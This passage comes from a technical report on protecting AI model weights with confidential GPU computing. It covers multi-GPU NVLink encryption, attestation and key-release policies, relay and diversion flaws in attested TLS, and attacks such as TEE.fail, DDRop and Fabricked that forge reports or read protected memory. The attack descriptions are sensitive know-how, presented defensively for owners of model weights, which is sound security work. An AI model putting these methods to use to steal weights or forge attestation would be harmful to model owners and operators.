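The four NVSwitches and their firmware are part of the TCB because they handle unencrypted data, and NVIDIA extended attestation to cover them. The other seven GPUs are also in the TCB, and a flaw in any one of them could expose its share of the weights, or the whole model during sharded training.

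In *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*, Agar describes running this mode at Chutes, a cloud service that uses machines owned by independent operators. He argues that host software cannot reach NVLink traffic because the links run entirely on the GPU board. He says firewalls inside each GPU also keep the host and the other GPUs out of protected memory. He acknowledges that these protections depend on NVIDIA having implemented them correctly, and he does not report testing them.

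The eight GPUs have to exchange data, so either the firewall makes an exception for GPUs in the same CVM, or the data passes through memory outside the CPR. Neither Agar nor NVIDIA's release notes specify which. The second would be worse, because the host may be able to read that memory over PCIe. A researcher could find out by running a model with known activations and searching the unprotected memory for them from the host.

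Protected PCIe launched with minimum versions of driver 570, CUDA 12.8 and firmware 1.7.0, and the August 2025 release raised the firmware minimum to 1.8.0. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, servers on 1.8.0 or later do not support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Version 1.7.1 is the last Hopper version with the debug-access flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in 2025, so returning to it would bring back the flaw. The hardware may still accept the old firmware even though the downgrade is unsupported, so the owner should still check the version through attestation.

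According to the August 2025 release notes, Protected PCIe also cannot replace the keys that encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPU while the CVM is running. NVIDIA warns that a sophisticated attacker with administrator access could record the ciphertext and try to break it, and tells users to restart the CVM when they need new keys. If a channel runs out of initialization vectors, its transfers fail and the application crashes, which is safer than reusing a vector. Blackwell's single-GPU mode could not replace its keys either in that release.

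### What it would take to tap an NVLink

*Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another NVIDIA forum thread, confirms that a physical attack could compromise data on Hopper's NVLink. The answer lists three practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can record and decode its traffic is probably harder to get than the PCIe equivalent. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board's wiring to attach that equipment. Attaching it might also disturb the signal enough to slow the system down or corrupt data, which the user could notice.

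Another obstacle is that an H100 has 18 links, spread over the four switches, so a tap on one would probably capture only about an eighteenth of that GPU's traffic. If the owner's software sends weights over NVLink during loading, a host operator could get around this by restarting the CVM repeatedly and tapping a different link each time.

These obstacles would stop a technician with a few minutes alone in the server room. A cloud company or government could practice on spare boards, and would probably find the attack easier than reading the HBM because the GPU package stays closed. Under Agar's interpretation, NVIDIA's threat model excludes the attack. An owner who uses Protected PCIe for valuable weights should therefore keep them off NVLink where possible.

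### Blackwell encrypts the links

Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink itself, so a recording of the traffic should contain only ciphertext, even during loading or sharded training. According to the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encryption runs at or near the full speed of the link.

The feature arrived later than NVIDIA's documents suggested. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs, but according to that month's release notes, a CVM could still use only one B200. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for confidential containers list the B300 as added in version 1.1.0, and NVIDIA used driver 595.71.05 for its B300 benchmark.

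The forum user's message shows that the mode runs, but a user inside the CVM cannot easily check what is on the wires, so users have to trust NVIDIA's claim that NVLink carries only ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not specify where the encryption ends. Data might stay encrypted from one GPU to another, or the switch might decrypt and re-encrypt it. In the second case, the NVSwitches would remain part of the TCB, and a compromised switch could still read the traffic.

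Blackwell's RTX PRO 6000 server card has no NVLink. Agar says Chutes runs several of these cards in one CVM, although NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the card only for single-GPU use. Data travels between the cards through the encrypted bounce buffers. The card also encrypts traffic to its memory chips, which are outside the GPU package. The same release notes mention no such encryption for the B200, which supports the assumption that weights in its HBM are plaintext.

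### Who controls the switches

A program called Fabric Manager configures the NVSwitches, including which GPUs can communicate. Under Protected PCIe, the switches belong to the CVM, so the host should not be able to reconfigure them while the model is running.

Operators have more choice with Blackwell. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* tells them to assign all of a server's GPUs and NVSwitches to the same confidential container. But Targon's *Intel TDX Blackwell GPU Setup*, a guide for operators of B200 servers, installs Fabric Manager on the host and mentions that Fabric Manager could also run in the CVM or in a separate maintenance virtual machine.

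A dishonest host that controls Fabric Manager could disconnect a GPU or try to redirect its traffic. Disconnecting it would only stop the work. Redirecting the traffic should give the host only ciphertext if the GPUs encrypt it for each other and the switch has no key. The host might also try to move a GPU that holds weights into a group with GPUs it controls. According to its notes for driver 580, NVIDIA requires a reset by default when a GPU moves between groups. The reset should wipe the weights. NVIDIA also has a "trusted" setting for these moves, so the owner of the weights should ask which setting the provider uses and where Fabric Manager runs.

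### Rubin and the whole rack

The Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack and, as VentureBeat reported, encrypts the links inside it. This would help owners of models too large for eight GPUs. It would also protect links that leave the circuit board, which may be easier for an attacker to reach.

The TCB grows as well, since the owner has to trust the firmware of all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA makes both kinds of chip, whereas the CPU in a Hopper or Blackwell HGX server comes from Intel or AMD. So the owner has to trust fewer companies, but a stolen NVIDIA signing key could do more damage. NVIDIA does not explain in its public descriptions whether the rack's switches handle plaintext.

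Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro are in full-scale production of Rubin systems, but customers may not yet be able to rent one in confidential mode. NVIDIA's list of supported platforms for confidential containers includes no NVL72 system.

| Configuration | NVLink traffic | Added to the TCB | Versions | Availability by October 2026 |
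|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU per CVM | None | The GPU | CUDA 12.4 at general release | Generally available since April 2024 |
| Protected PCIe on HGX H100 and H200 | Unencrypted | Eight GPUs and four NVSwitches | Driver 570, CUDA 12.8 and firmware 1.7.0 at launch; later firmware 1.8.0 | In use at Chutes |
| HGX B200 and B300 | Encrypted among up to eight GPUs | Up to eight GPUs; unclear for the switches | Driver 590 reported to work on the B200; 595.71.05 tested on the B300 | Corvex announced production use in March 2026 |
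| Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted among 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs; unclear for the switches | No confirmed minimum | Partner systems due in the second half of 2026; CoreWeave plans to offer it |

The table lists only providers that have made public statements about these modes, so other clouds may offer them too. For example, NVIDIA lists Microsoft's Azure Hyper-V among the hypervisors that Protected PCIe supports, but this does not show that Azure rents out servers that use it.

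### Traffic between servers

NVLink encryption ends at the edge of the server, or of the rack for Rubin. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 2 bytes per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, so the model needs at least four of these servers, connected by an ordinary data-center network. NVIDIA uses InfiniBand or Ethernet for traffic between Rubin racks.

On ordinary servers, a feature called GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read GPU memory directly. The August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing, because the network card is outside the protected area. Data must take a longer route:

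1. The GPU encrypts the data and places it in the bounce buffer.
2. The CVM decrypts the data into its private memory.
3. Software in the CVM encrypts it again, this time for the other server.
4. The network card sends the ciphertext, and the other server repeats the process in reverse.

NVIDIA's hardware handles the first step, but the owner is responsible for the third. If the owner's software skips it, the host operator can read the traffic without any special equipment. When two servers share a sharded training job on the 140 GB model, each stores 70 GB and must receive the other 70 GB during every pass. One pass without network encryption would therefore expose the complete model to an operator who controlled both servers. Each server should also verify the other's attestation before sending any weights, because encryption doesn't protect weights sent to an attacker's machine.

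The longer route is slow because the data is encrypted or decrypted six times, four of them on the CPUs. Splitting the model so that each server holds a group of whole layers reduces the traffic, because only activations then cross the network, and only between one server's last layer and the next server's first.

### What multi-GPU protection costs

Agar found that tensor parallelism was unusable in confidential mode on servers without NVLink. The fixed delay of about 330 microseconds that Yin and Wang measured for a small transfer on the B300 helps explain why. Each of the 160 exchanges per token in the Llama 2 example needs more than one such transfer, but even one per exchange would add about 53 milliseconds per token. Agar reports that these servers work well when each GPU runs its own complete copy of a model, but the model then has to fit on one GPU.

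With NVLink, the losses are much smaller. In NVIDIA's B300 benchmark, confidential mode reduced throughput by up to 7.5% with 1,024-token inputs and up to 3.6% with 8,192-token inputs.

These figures cover the total slowdown from confidential mode, so they do not show how much NVLink encryption adds. For comparison, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports performance losses of 4–8% on H100s, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. NVIDIA ran its baseline without symmetric memory, an option in the serving software that speeds up communication between GPUs. A normal server with that option on might be faster, which would make the slowdown from confidential mode larger than NVIDIA measured.

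Chrapek and colleagues also measured the effect of splitting a model across two CPUs. Intel TDX reduced performance by 5.51–10.68% on one CPU and by 12.11–23.81% on two. They attribute the increase partly to encryption on the link between the CPUs, and partly to drivers that could not keep each CPU's data in its own memory. GPUs with fast encryption hardware in their links may lose less performance, but a benchmark on one GPU does not reliably predict the loss on eight.

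NVIDIA warned in its August 2025 release notes of a slowdown of up to 10% when Protected PCIe is used with version 2.26.2 of NCCL, the only communication library that the mode supports. Version 2.26.3 fixes the problem.

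## What GPU attestation proves before weights are released

The owner of the 140 GB model has to decide whether to send the model's decryption key to a machine they cannot see. They base this decision on signed reports that the machine's CPU and GPUs send to the owner's key server.

### How a GPU proves that it is genuine

NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to that GPU. Anyone can use the public key to check signatures made with the private key.

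The H100 signs its reports with an attestation key, which is separate from its identity key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives the attestation key pair from its fused secret and measurements (hashes) of its firmware. Altered firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key. The GPU then uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, completing a chain of five certificates in which the holder of each certificate signs the next one.

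| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own stored copy | Starting point that the verifier trusts without further proof |
| Model | NVIDIA driver | Links the root to the provisioner |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA driver | Signs the identity certificates of individual GPUs |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies one particular GPU |
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking that GPU's reports |

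The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise, a compromised driver could forge the whole certificate chain for a fake GPU.

Gu and colleagues link the device identity certificate to the GSP's Boot ROM, which suggests that the GSP rather than SEC2 signs the H100's reports.

NVIDIA can revoke a certificate, for example if someone extracts a GPU's private key. The verifier therefore checks the status of each certificate in the chain with an online NVIDIA service. The host operator controls the network and can block these requests, so the verifier should reject the GPU if it gets no response.

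### Reading the signed report

The verifier also sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before, and the GPU includes it in the signed report. This prevents the host from reusing an earlier report.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. A separate block gives the driver and VBIOS versions. The verifier downloads the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) for each of these two versions from NVIDIA and checks NVIDIA's signature on both files through a separate certificate chain. It then compares every record with the values allowed in the files and fails the GPU if any record doesn't match.

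The verifier chooses the RIM by the version in the report, so it compares old firmware with the RIM for that old firmware. The hashes will match, and the GPU will pass unless NVIDIA has withdrawn that RIM or its certificate. The comparison therefore shows that NVIDIA released the firmware and nobody altered it. It doesn't show that the firmware is recent, so an owner who wants recent firmware needs a separate rule.

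If all the checks succeed, software in the CVM can switch the GPU to a "ready" state. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of H100s and Intel TDX on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, found that the GPU would not run any work after each reboot until this was done. The attestation report does not show the owner whether the GPU is in this state. An intruder in the CVM could also set it, so it guards against mistakes more than attacks.

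### NVIDIA's remote service or a local verifier

NVIDIA can check the GPU's report through its Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). In CENSUS's test, software in the CVM sent the report to NRAS, which returned a signed token with claims about the GPU. The client then verified the token and compared the claims with its own policy. Gu and colleagues instead describe a local verifier, a program in the CVM that performs the same checks as NRAS and contacts NVIDIA only for the RIMs and the revocation status.

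| Where the checks run | What the owner must also trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| NRAS | The service, its administrators and its token-signing key | A false token makes a fake or outdated GPU pass |
| Local verifier in the CVM | The verifier program and the guest operating system | An altered guest reports success without checking anything |
| Owner's key server | The owner's own verification software | A mistake in that software lets a bad report pass |

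An owner who uses NRAS has to trust an online service in addition to NVIDIA's chips and firmware. NVIDIA runs the service, so the owner doesn't have to trust another company, but someone who took it over could approve fake GPUs without NVIDIA's firmware-signing key.

CENSUS describes the same problem with Intel Trust Authority, Intel's equivalent service for CPU reports. A client that accepts the token without comparing it with the original report trusts the service instead of the hardware. The testers found an apparently unintentional bug in that service and reported it to Intel.

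A local verifier has a different weakness, because its result can't be trusted until the CPU's report shows that the CVM contains the genuine verifier program. The owner can avoid both problems by having the CVM send the GPU's signed report and certificates to the key server and checking them there. This takes more work but adds the fewest parties the owner must trust.

### How the key reaches the CVM

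Suppose the owner wants to run the model on a server with Intel TDX and eight H100s in Protected PCIe mode. The release could work like this:

1. The owner builds a disk image with the operating system, driver and inference server, but no weights or keys, and calculates the measurements that it should produce.
2. The host starts a CVM from the image. Software inside creates a new key pair and asks the key server for a nonce.
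3. The CPU signs a report on the CVM. The report has a 64-byte field called REPORTDATA that the guest can fill as it likes, and here it holds a hash of the nonce and the new public key.
4. The CVM collects reports from the eight GPUs and four NVSwitches and sends them to the key server with the CPU's report.
5. The key server checks everything against the owner's policy. If it all passes, the server encrypts the decryption key with the CVM's public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can open it.

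The key server must also verify that the GPU reports come through the same CVM as the CPU report. CENSUS solved this by putting the hash of the CVM's network certificate in REPORTDATA and collecting the GPU result over a connection that used that certificate. Intel's service was meant to check both kinds of report together, but the testers could not get this to work on Google Cloud.

An alternative is to seal the key to the CVM with a virtual security chip, which releases the key only when the machine starts in the same measured state. The CVM can then restart without contacting a key server. CENSUS points out that the owner cannot revoke such a key, even after discovering that the guest is compromised. With a key server, the owner can refuse the next release, though this does not remove weights already in memory.

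### What each missing check would let through

| Check in the owner's policy | What the host operator could do without it |
|---|---|
| REPORTDATA matches the nonce and public key | Replay an old report with their own public key and receive the decryption key |
| The CPU's certificates are valid and its firmware is current | Use a known flaw in old CPU firmware to read the CVM's memory |
| The CVM is not in debug mode | Read the weights and keys through the debugging interface |
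| Guest firmware, kernel and root file system match the owner's image | Start an altered system that copies the weights |
| Application and its settings match the expected hash | Run a program on the genuine operating system that exports the key |
| Every GPU and switch has a valid, unrevoked certificate | Attach a fake device that keeps the weights it receives |
| Every GPU is in its production setting | Supply a GPU in DevTools, with performance counters open |
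| VBIOS comes from firmware release 1.8.0 or later | Supply a GPU with the debug-access flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in 2025 |

**Debug mode.** Intel lets developers start a CVM in a mode where the host can inspect its memory. The debug flag is separate from the measurements of the guest software, so a key server that checked only the measurements would release the key to a CVM the host can read. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) reported incomplete debug checks in the verification code of dstack, an open-source system that runs containers in TDX machines and gives them keys. It also found that dstack's verification library did not check for revoked certificates. Phala Network, the developer, responded to the findings in a later version.

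A GPU with the flawed 1.7.1 firmware would pass the RIM comparison, so only the minimum-version rule in the last row would reject it. Owners should test new driver versions before they raise the driver minimum. When CENSUS installed driver 565 instead of the 550 version that the deployment guide specified, the guest's kernel crashed.

**Unmeasured guest software.** TDX records the guest's boot process in registers. Software can add to the runtime registers but cannot reset them. In dstack, the registers cover the virtual firmware, the kernel, and its command line, which includes the root file system's hash. Applications can use another register, RTMR3, where dstack records a hash of the container settings before it requests any keys.

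A key server that ignored RTMR3 would accept any application on a genuine dstack system, including one that prints the decryption key. Dstack gives each application an ID, but the ID stays the same when someone changes the settings, so it cannot replace the hash. zkSecurity also reported that code running before the containers start could leak secrets from the default key server.

Other products have had similar flaws. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists two advisories from August 2026. Cocos AI, a platform for running AI in CVMs, could accept AMD reports with an empty or missing REPORTDATA field. Contrast, a confidential-container product from Edgeless Systems, generated policies that did not detect every substituted container image.

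Owners cannot independently verify all the expected values either. CENSUS calculated one register exactly from its own kernel image. It could confirm the virtual firmware's measurement with a Google tool, but Google does not publish the firmware's source code. It also found no way to rebuild Intel's TDX module and compare the result. The policy will therefore contain some hashes that the owner accepts on trust.

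### What a valid report does not prove

An attestation report can show that the GPU runs a particular firmware version, but not that the version is free of flaws. Version 1.7.1, for example, had the same valid signature before and after NVIDIA disclosed the firmware's debug-access problem.

Similarly, the CPU's report can identify the inference server in the owner's image, but the expected hash is computed from that server with any exploitable bugs included, so a vulnerable server would still match. According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that certifies a platform's reports, so it could sign a false report that passes every certificate check, although CENSUS considers this unlikely.

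The GPU's report also doesn't verify the integrity of the NVIDIA driver in the CVM. It includes the driver's version and hashes of the firmware that the driver loaded, but CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could load genuine firmware and still tamper with the encryption keys. To prevent this, the owner has to include the driver in the guest measurements. A dishonest guest could also present a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere as if it came from its own GPU, so the GPU's evidence is reliable only if the CPU's evidence is.

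An attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is. An H100 in a guarded data center and one in an attacker's laboratory have the same kind of certificate and the same measurements. Because each GPU's identity certificate is unique, the owner of the weights could accept only GPUs on a list. But someone trustworthy must compile that list, and a thief can move a listed GPU afterwards. Sardar and colleagues report that standards participants have raised the same question about lists of CPU identifiers.

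*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes additional proof of which organisation runs the machine, so that the weights' owner can reject machines outside a trusted operator's premises. This would help against a thief with stolen hardware, but not against a trusted operator who tries to steal the weights.

Finally, the machine can change after it has produced the report. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust relationships in CVMs, describes attestation as a way to verify a workload's initial state. An intruder who exploits the inference server an hour later does not change the boot measurements. Physical attacks can also change the machine. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a device on the memory bus to put a TDX machine into debug mode and forge its reports. The key server can request new reports at intervals, but a failed check cannot protect weights that the attacker has already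 copied.

### Diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS

Many systems combine attestation with TLS, which encrypts network traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds the CPU's report, so an owner uploading a decryption key can check the CVM at the other end. In 2026, research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that the common forms of attested TLS have serious weaknesses.

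In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the owner's connection to a different machine that runs the same approved software, perhaps one in their own laboratory. The report passes because it comes from a real CVM, so the owner would send the key for the model weights to a machine that the attacker can physically attack. Sardar (2026) describes the core problem as binding the evidence to a server that nobody has authenticated. Sardar, Mariam Moustafa and Tuomas Aura analyzed diversion in a paper at AsiaCCS 2026, a security conference.

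In a relay attack, the attacker first obtains the temporary private key that a genuine CVM uses for TLS, then presents that CVM's report over their own connection to the owner. Because the report is genuine, it passes the owner's check, and the owner encrypts the data for the attacker. News coverage, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), treats the two attacks as one, but the tests of seven binding methods were about relay attacks.

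Each binding method puts some value in REPORTDATA to tie the report to the connection. Sardar and colleagues tested four values, plus three combinations of them: a random number from the TLS handshake, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and an "early exporter", which TLS computes at the start of the handshake. They used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and their model allowed the temporary private key to leak. None of the seven methods prevented relay attacks. The researchers explain that the report must be bound to a secret that only the two ends of the connection share.

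They had reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. It was published as CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) reports that no complete workaround exists, though current firmware and stricter policies reduce the risk.

| System or body | Response, according to Sardar and colleagues |
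|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published advisories in March and August 2026 |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory on 29 July; still vulnerable in September |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | No dated reply listed; still vulnerable in September |
| Privasys | Acknowledged the flaw in July; moved two libraries to a different design on 4 September |
| Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived its vulnerable implementation on 22 July |
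| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS | Authors of one vulnerable draft withdrew it on 23 July |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Published its own record of the flaw in March |

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the research. Sardar notes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that, in Meta's case, an extensive review by the security company Trail of Bits had not found the attacks. He also writes that the IETF has acknowledged them, but the evidence he and his colleagues cite is messages from individual participants, some of whom reproduced the results. Germany's information-security office, BSI, commented more broadly that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements for digital sovereignty.

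### How much the TLS flaws matter for weights

To carry out the relay attack, an attacker must first get the temporary key, which OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Someone who can read that key from the CVM's memory can probably read the weights' decryption key there too, so the relay may gain them little. Sardar and colleagues reply that the key could also be predictable because of poor random numbers. They cite a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values, but they do not claim that it has exposed a key in any attested-TLS product.

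*TEE Anchor* views binding the report to the server's certificate more favorably, calling it robust. The disagreement is about whether the certificate's private key can leak. If the key stays secret, an attacker cannot use the certificate in their own connection.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, published by Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, argues that the research broke a way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. That is accurate, but an owner who sends a key over a vulnerable connection can still lose it. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because the flaw has a higher severity score than several hardware attacks. The comparison is weak because two of the physical attacks they list have no score.

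Sardar and colleagues prefer to send the attestation report after the handshake and bind it to a secret from that connection. Sardar helped write the proposal for this design, which is still undergoing formal analysis. A rival IETF draft calls for one report during the handshake and another afterwards. They accept that the later report may stop relay attacks but see no reason to keep the earlier one.

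Guarding against diversion requires an additional check, because a report from the wrong machine can still be correctly bound to its connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a valid server identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different machines. Its system, TLSLatch, ties the report to the current connection and authenticates the service separately. The owner's key server should likewise check the report and the service's identity on the same connection before it sends the decryption key.

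## Attacks on the host processor that also defeat the GPU's protection

An attacker who can read the CVM's private memory can take the weights without finding any flaw in the GPU. While the model loads, that memory holds the decryption key, the plaintext weights and the GPU's session keys, so the attacker can copy the weights directly or decrypt recorded PCIe traffic. Gu and colleagues explain that GPU-CC adopts the threat assumptions of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, so a flaw in either processor's protection also weakens the GPU's.

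An attacker who can forge the CPU's attestation report doesn't need to read a CVM's memory, because the owner's key server will send them the key. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that this was possible with cheap equipment.

### How TEE.fail extracted an Intel signing key

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) fitted an interposer to a server's DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted data going to and from the processor. They built the setup for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

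A recording of encrypted data is useful to an attacker because the encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel and AMD processors mix the memory address into the encryption, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. But writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An observer cannot decrypt it, but can recognise a repeated value. If they know what the program was computing, they can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts.

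The team used this method on Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, a program that vouches for the attestation key that signs TDX reports. The enclave does this with its own key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. For each signature, the enclave picks a secret, single-use number that determines which values it looks up in a table. The researchers recognised those values in their recording of a single signature and recovered the number, which they could then use with the signature to calculate the PCK. The machine was fully patched, and Intel's verification gave it the best possible status, "UpToDate".

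With the PCK, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports for CVMs that did not exist. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that still passed as UpToDate. According to the essay, the attack takes about 15 minutes. Afterwards, the attacker can sign reports on any computer.

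The interposer could record only one memory channel, so the team also had to change the host's operating system to steer the relevant data to that channel. A cloud operator has both physical access and control of the operating system, while a visiting technician usually has only physical access.

Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest server processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but it does not stop a device on the memory bus from doing so. The team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside an SEV-SNP machine with this feature, even though the signing code was designed to resist timing attacks. They do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

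### Passing NVIDIA attestation with another computer's GPU

The GPU's report is separate from the CPU's and does not tie the GPU to a particular CVM. Normally the CPU's report makes up for this by showing that the CVM runs the owner's software, which collects reports only from GPUs attached to that CVM. If the CPU's report is forged, the owner no longer knows what software collected the GPU's report, or on which machine.

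Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's container system. They presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications without TEE protection, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA attestation. A user who had checked the evidence carefully would still have sent their data to an unprotected program, where the operator could read it.

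A fresh nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other computer, where a genuine GPU will sign it. A stronger design would have the GPU sign something unique to its encrypted session with one CVM. The attacker would then need a real GPU of their own. But they could attach it to an ordinary virtual machine, complete the key exchange themselves and present a forged CPU report alongside the genuine GPU report. According to public accounts of how the session starts, the CVM verifies the GPU but not the reverse. Tying the two reports together would therefore make the fraud harder without preventing it, because the owner still has to be able to trust the CPU's report.

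### What this means before releasing a key

A forger with a stolen PCK can pass every check recommended for the 140 GB model's key server. They can forge a report with the expected hash of the owner's disk image, debug mode marked as off and a hash of their own public key in REPORTDATA, and get the GPU reports from a compliant server. The key server then encrypts the model's decryption key with the forger's public key. The forger recovers that key and uses it to decrypt a copy of the model file from the provider's storage. They can then run the model on a different server, without a confidential GPU.

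An attacker can buy a suitable server, extract its PCK at home and answer the key server from there. If the key server accepts every genuine Intel processor, guards at the data center the owner chose can't prevent this. The forged reports still carry the identity of the processor whose key was stolen, so Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific CPUs known to be in physically secure places. If the owner keeps such a list and gets it from someone other than the host operator, the attacker has to physically attack one of the listed machines.

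A list does not help if the company that runs those machines is the thief. Protecting Intel's signing enclaves would not be enough either, because an attacker can take keys from the application's own enclave. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX, and the private key they took gave them the network's master key. On a server loading the 140 GB model, the obvious target would be the private key that protects the delivery of the decryption key, because the CVM uses it in a predictable calculation.

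Reading the weights themselves with the dictionary method looks harder. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes the method as working on "low entropy" data, which has few likely values, whereas a block of weights has a great many. But deterministic encryption may leak weights in other ways. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by analyzing ciphertext.

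### Other attacks on the memory bus

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack that some of the same researchers had disclosed four weeks earlier. WireTap also cost under $1,000 and extracted an Intel signing key in under 45 minutes, but only from SGX on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory. Battering RAM, another attack from that autumn, also needed DDR4, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use. Intel lists its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

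Besides recording data, Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can reach protected data through the other address. SecurityWeek reports that the attack device cost $50 and broke both SGX and SEV-SNP. BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD, needed $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD processors now check for such duplicate addresses when the server starts, but Battering RAM creates them later (The Hacker News, 2025).

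DDRop, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, exploits the lack of a freshness check, meaning the processor does not verify that the data it reads from encrypted memory is current. De Meulemeester and colleagues built a device that drops selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. The DDRop device runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

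According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack requires a device that costs under $200 and control of the server's software. The researchers gained full control of a protected virtual machine on TDX, but the effect on SEV-SNP was more limited. They have published the design and code, so others can now repeat the attack without their expertise.

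### Attacks that need only software

A remote intruder who has taken over a hypervisor cannot install an interposer, so software attacks matter more for that attacker. They also matter more to a model owner who trusts the data center's physical security but not its administrators. Several recent software attacks target AMD processors.

SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of the server's memory. AMD's security processor must set up this table before any CVM starts. Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, interferes with how the chip routes memory traffic during start-up. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked gave a malicious host full read and write access to CVM memory, let it forge attestation reports and worked every time. Mior, a later attack, sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains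 that the start-up checks then pass, although the protections were never set up. The attacker can again read and change CVM memory or forge reports. Khandelwal's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* adds that Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the server's start-up firmware. Skyfall, another attack, requires control of only the hypervisor, but it can only read data.

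*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) shows that a malicious host can change the stack pointer, the register that shows where a program keeps its temporary data, for a program running inside the CVM. This can redirect the program, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker could use it to run their own code inside the CVM. On a GPU server, such code could read the weights during loading, like any other privileged program in the CVM.

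Owners can usually protect themselves from a patched flaw by requiring the new firmware version in the CPU's report. AMD's processors sign these reports with a different key for each firmware version, so old firmware normally cannot pass as new. The BadFuse attack undermines this protection on Milan, AMD's third-generation EPYC processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that someone who can run code on the chip's security processor can extract the secret root seed from which the chip derives these keys. That person can then compute the key for any firmware version, and a later update does not change the seed. An owner who needs certainty would have to stop accepting the affected chips.

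The table lists the main attacks that bear on confidential GPU servers.

| Attack | Protection broken | Access needed | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | SEV-SNP | Physical, $10 of equipment | Checks at start-up | SecurityWeek; The Hacker News |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 | Physical, $50 device | None without redesigned encryption | SecurityWeek; The Hacker News |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 | Physical, under $1,000, plus host software | None planned | Chuang and colleagues |
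| DDRop | SGX and TDX; limited effect on SEV-SNP | Brief physical access, under $200, plus host software | No simple software patch | SC Media |
| Heracles | SEV-SNP | Malicious hypervisor | AMD released mitigations | The Hacker News |
| StackWarp | SEV-SNP | Privileged control of the host | AMD released patches | The Hacker News |
| Fabricked | SEV-SNP | Malicious host software | AMD released firmware updates | Tom's Hardware |
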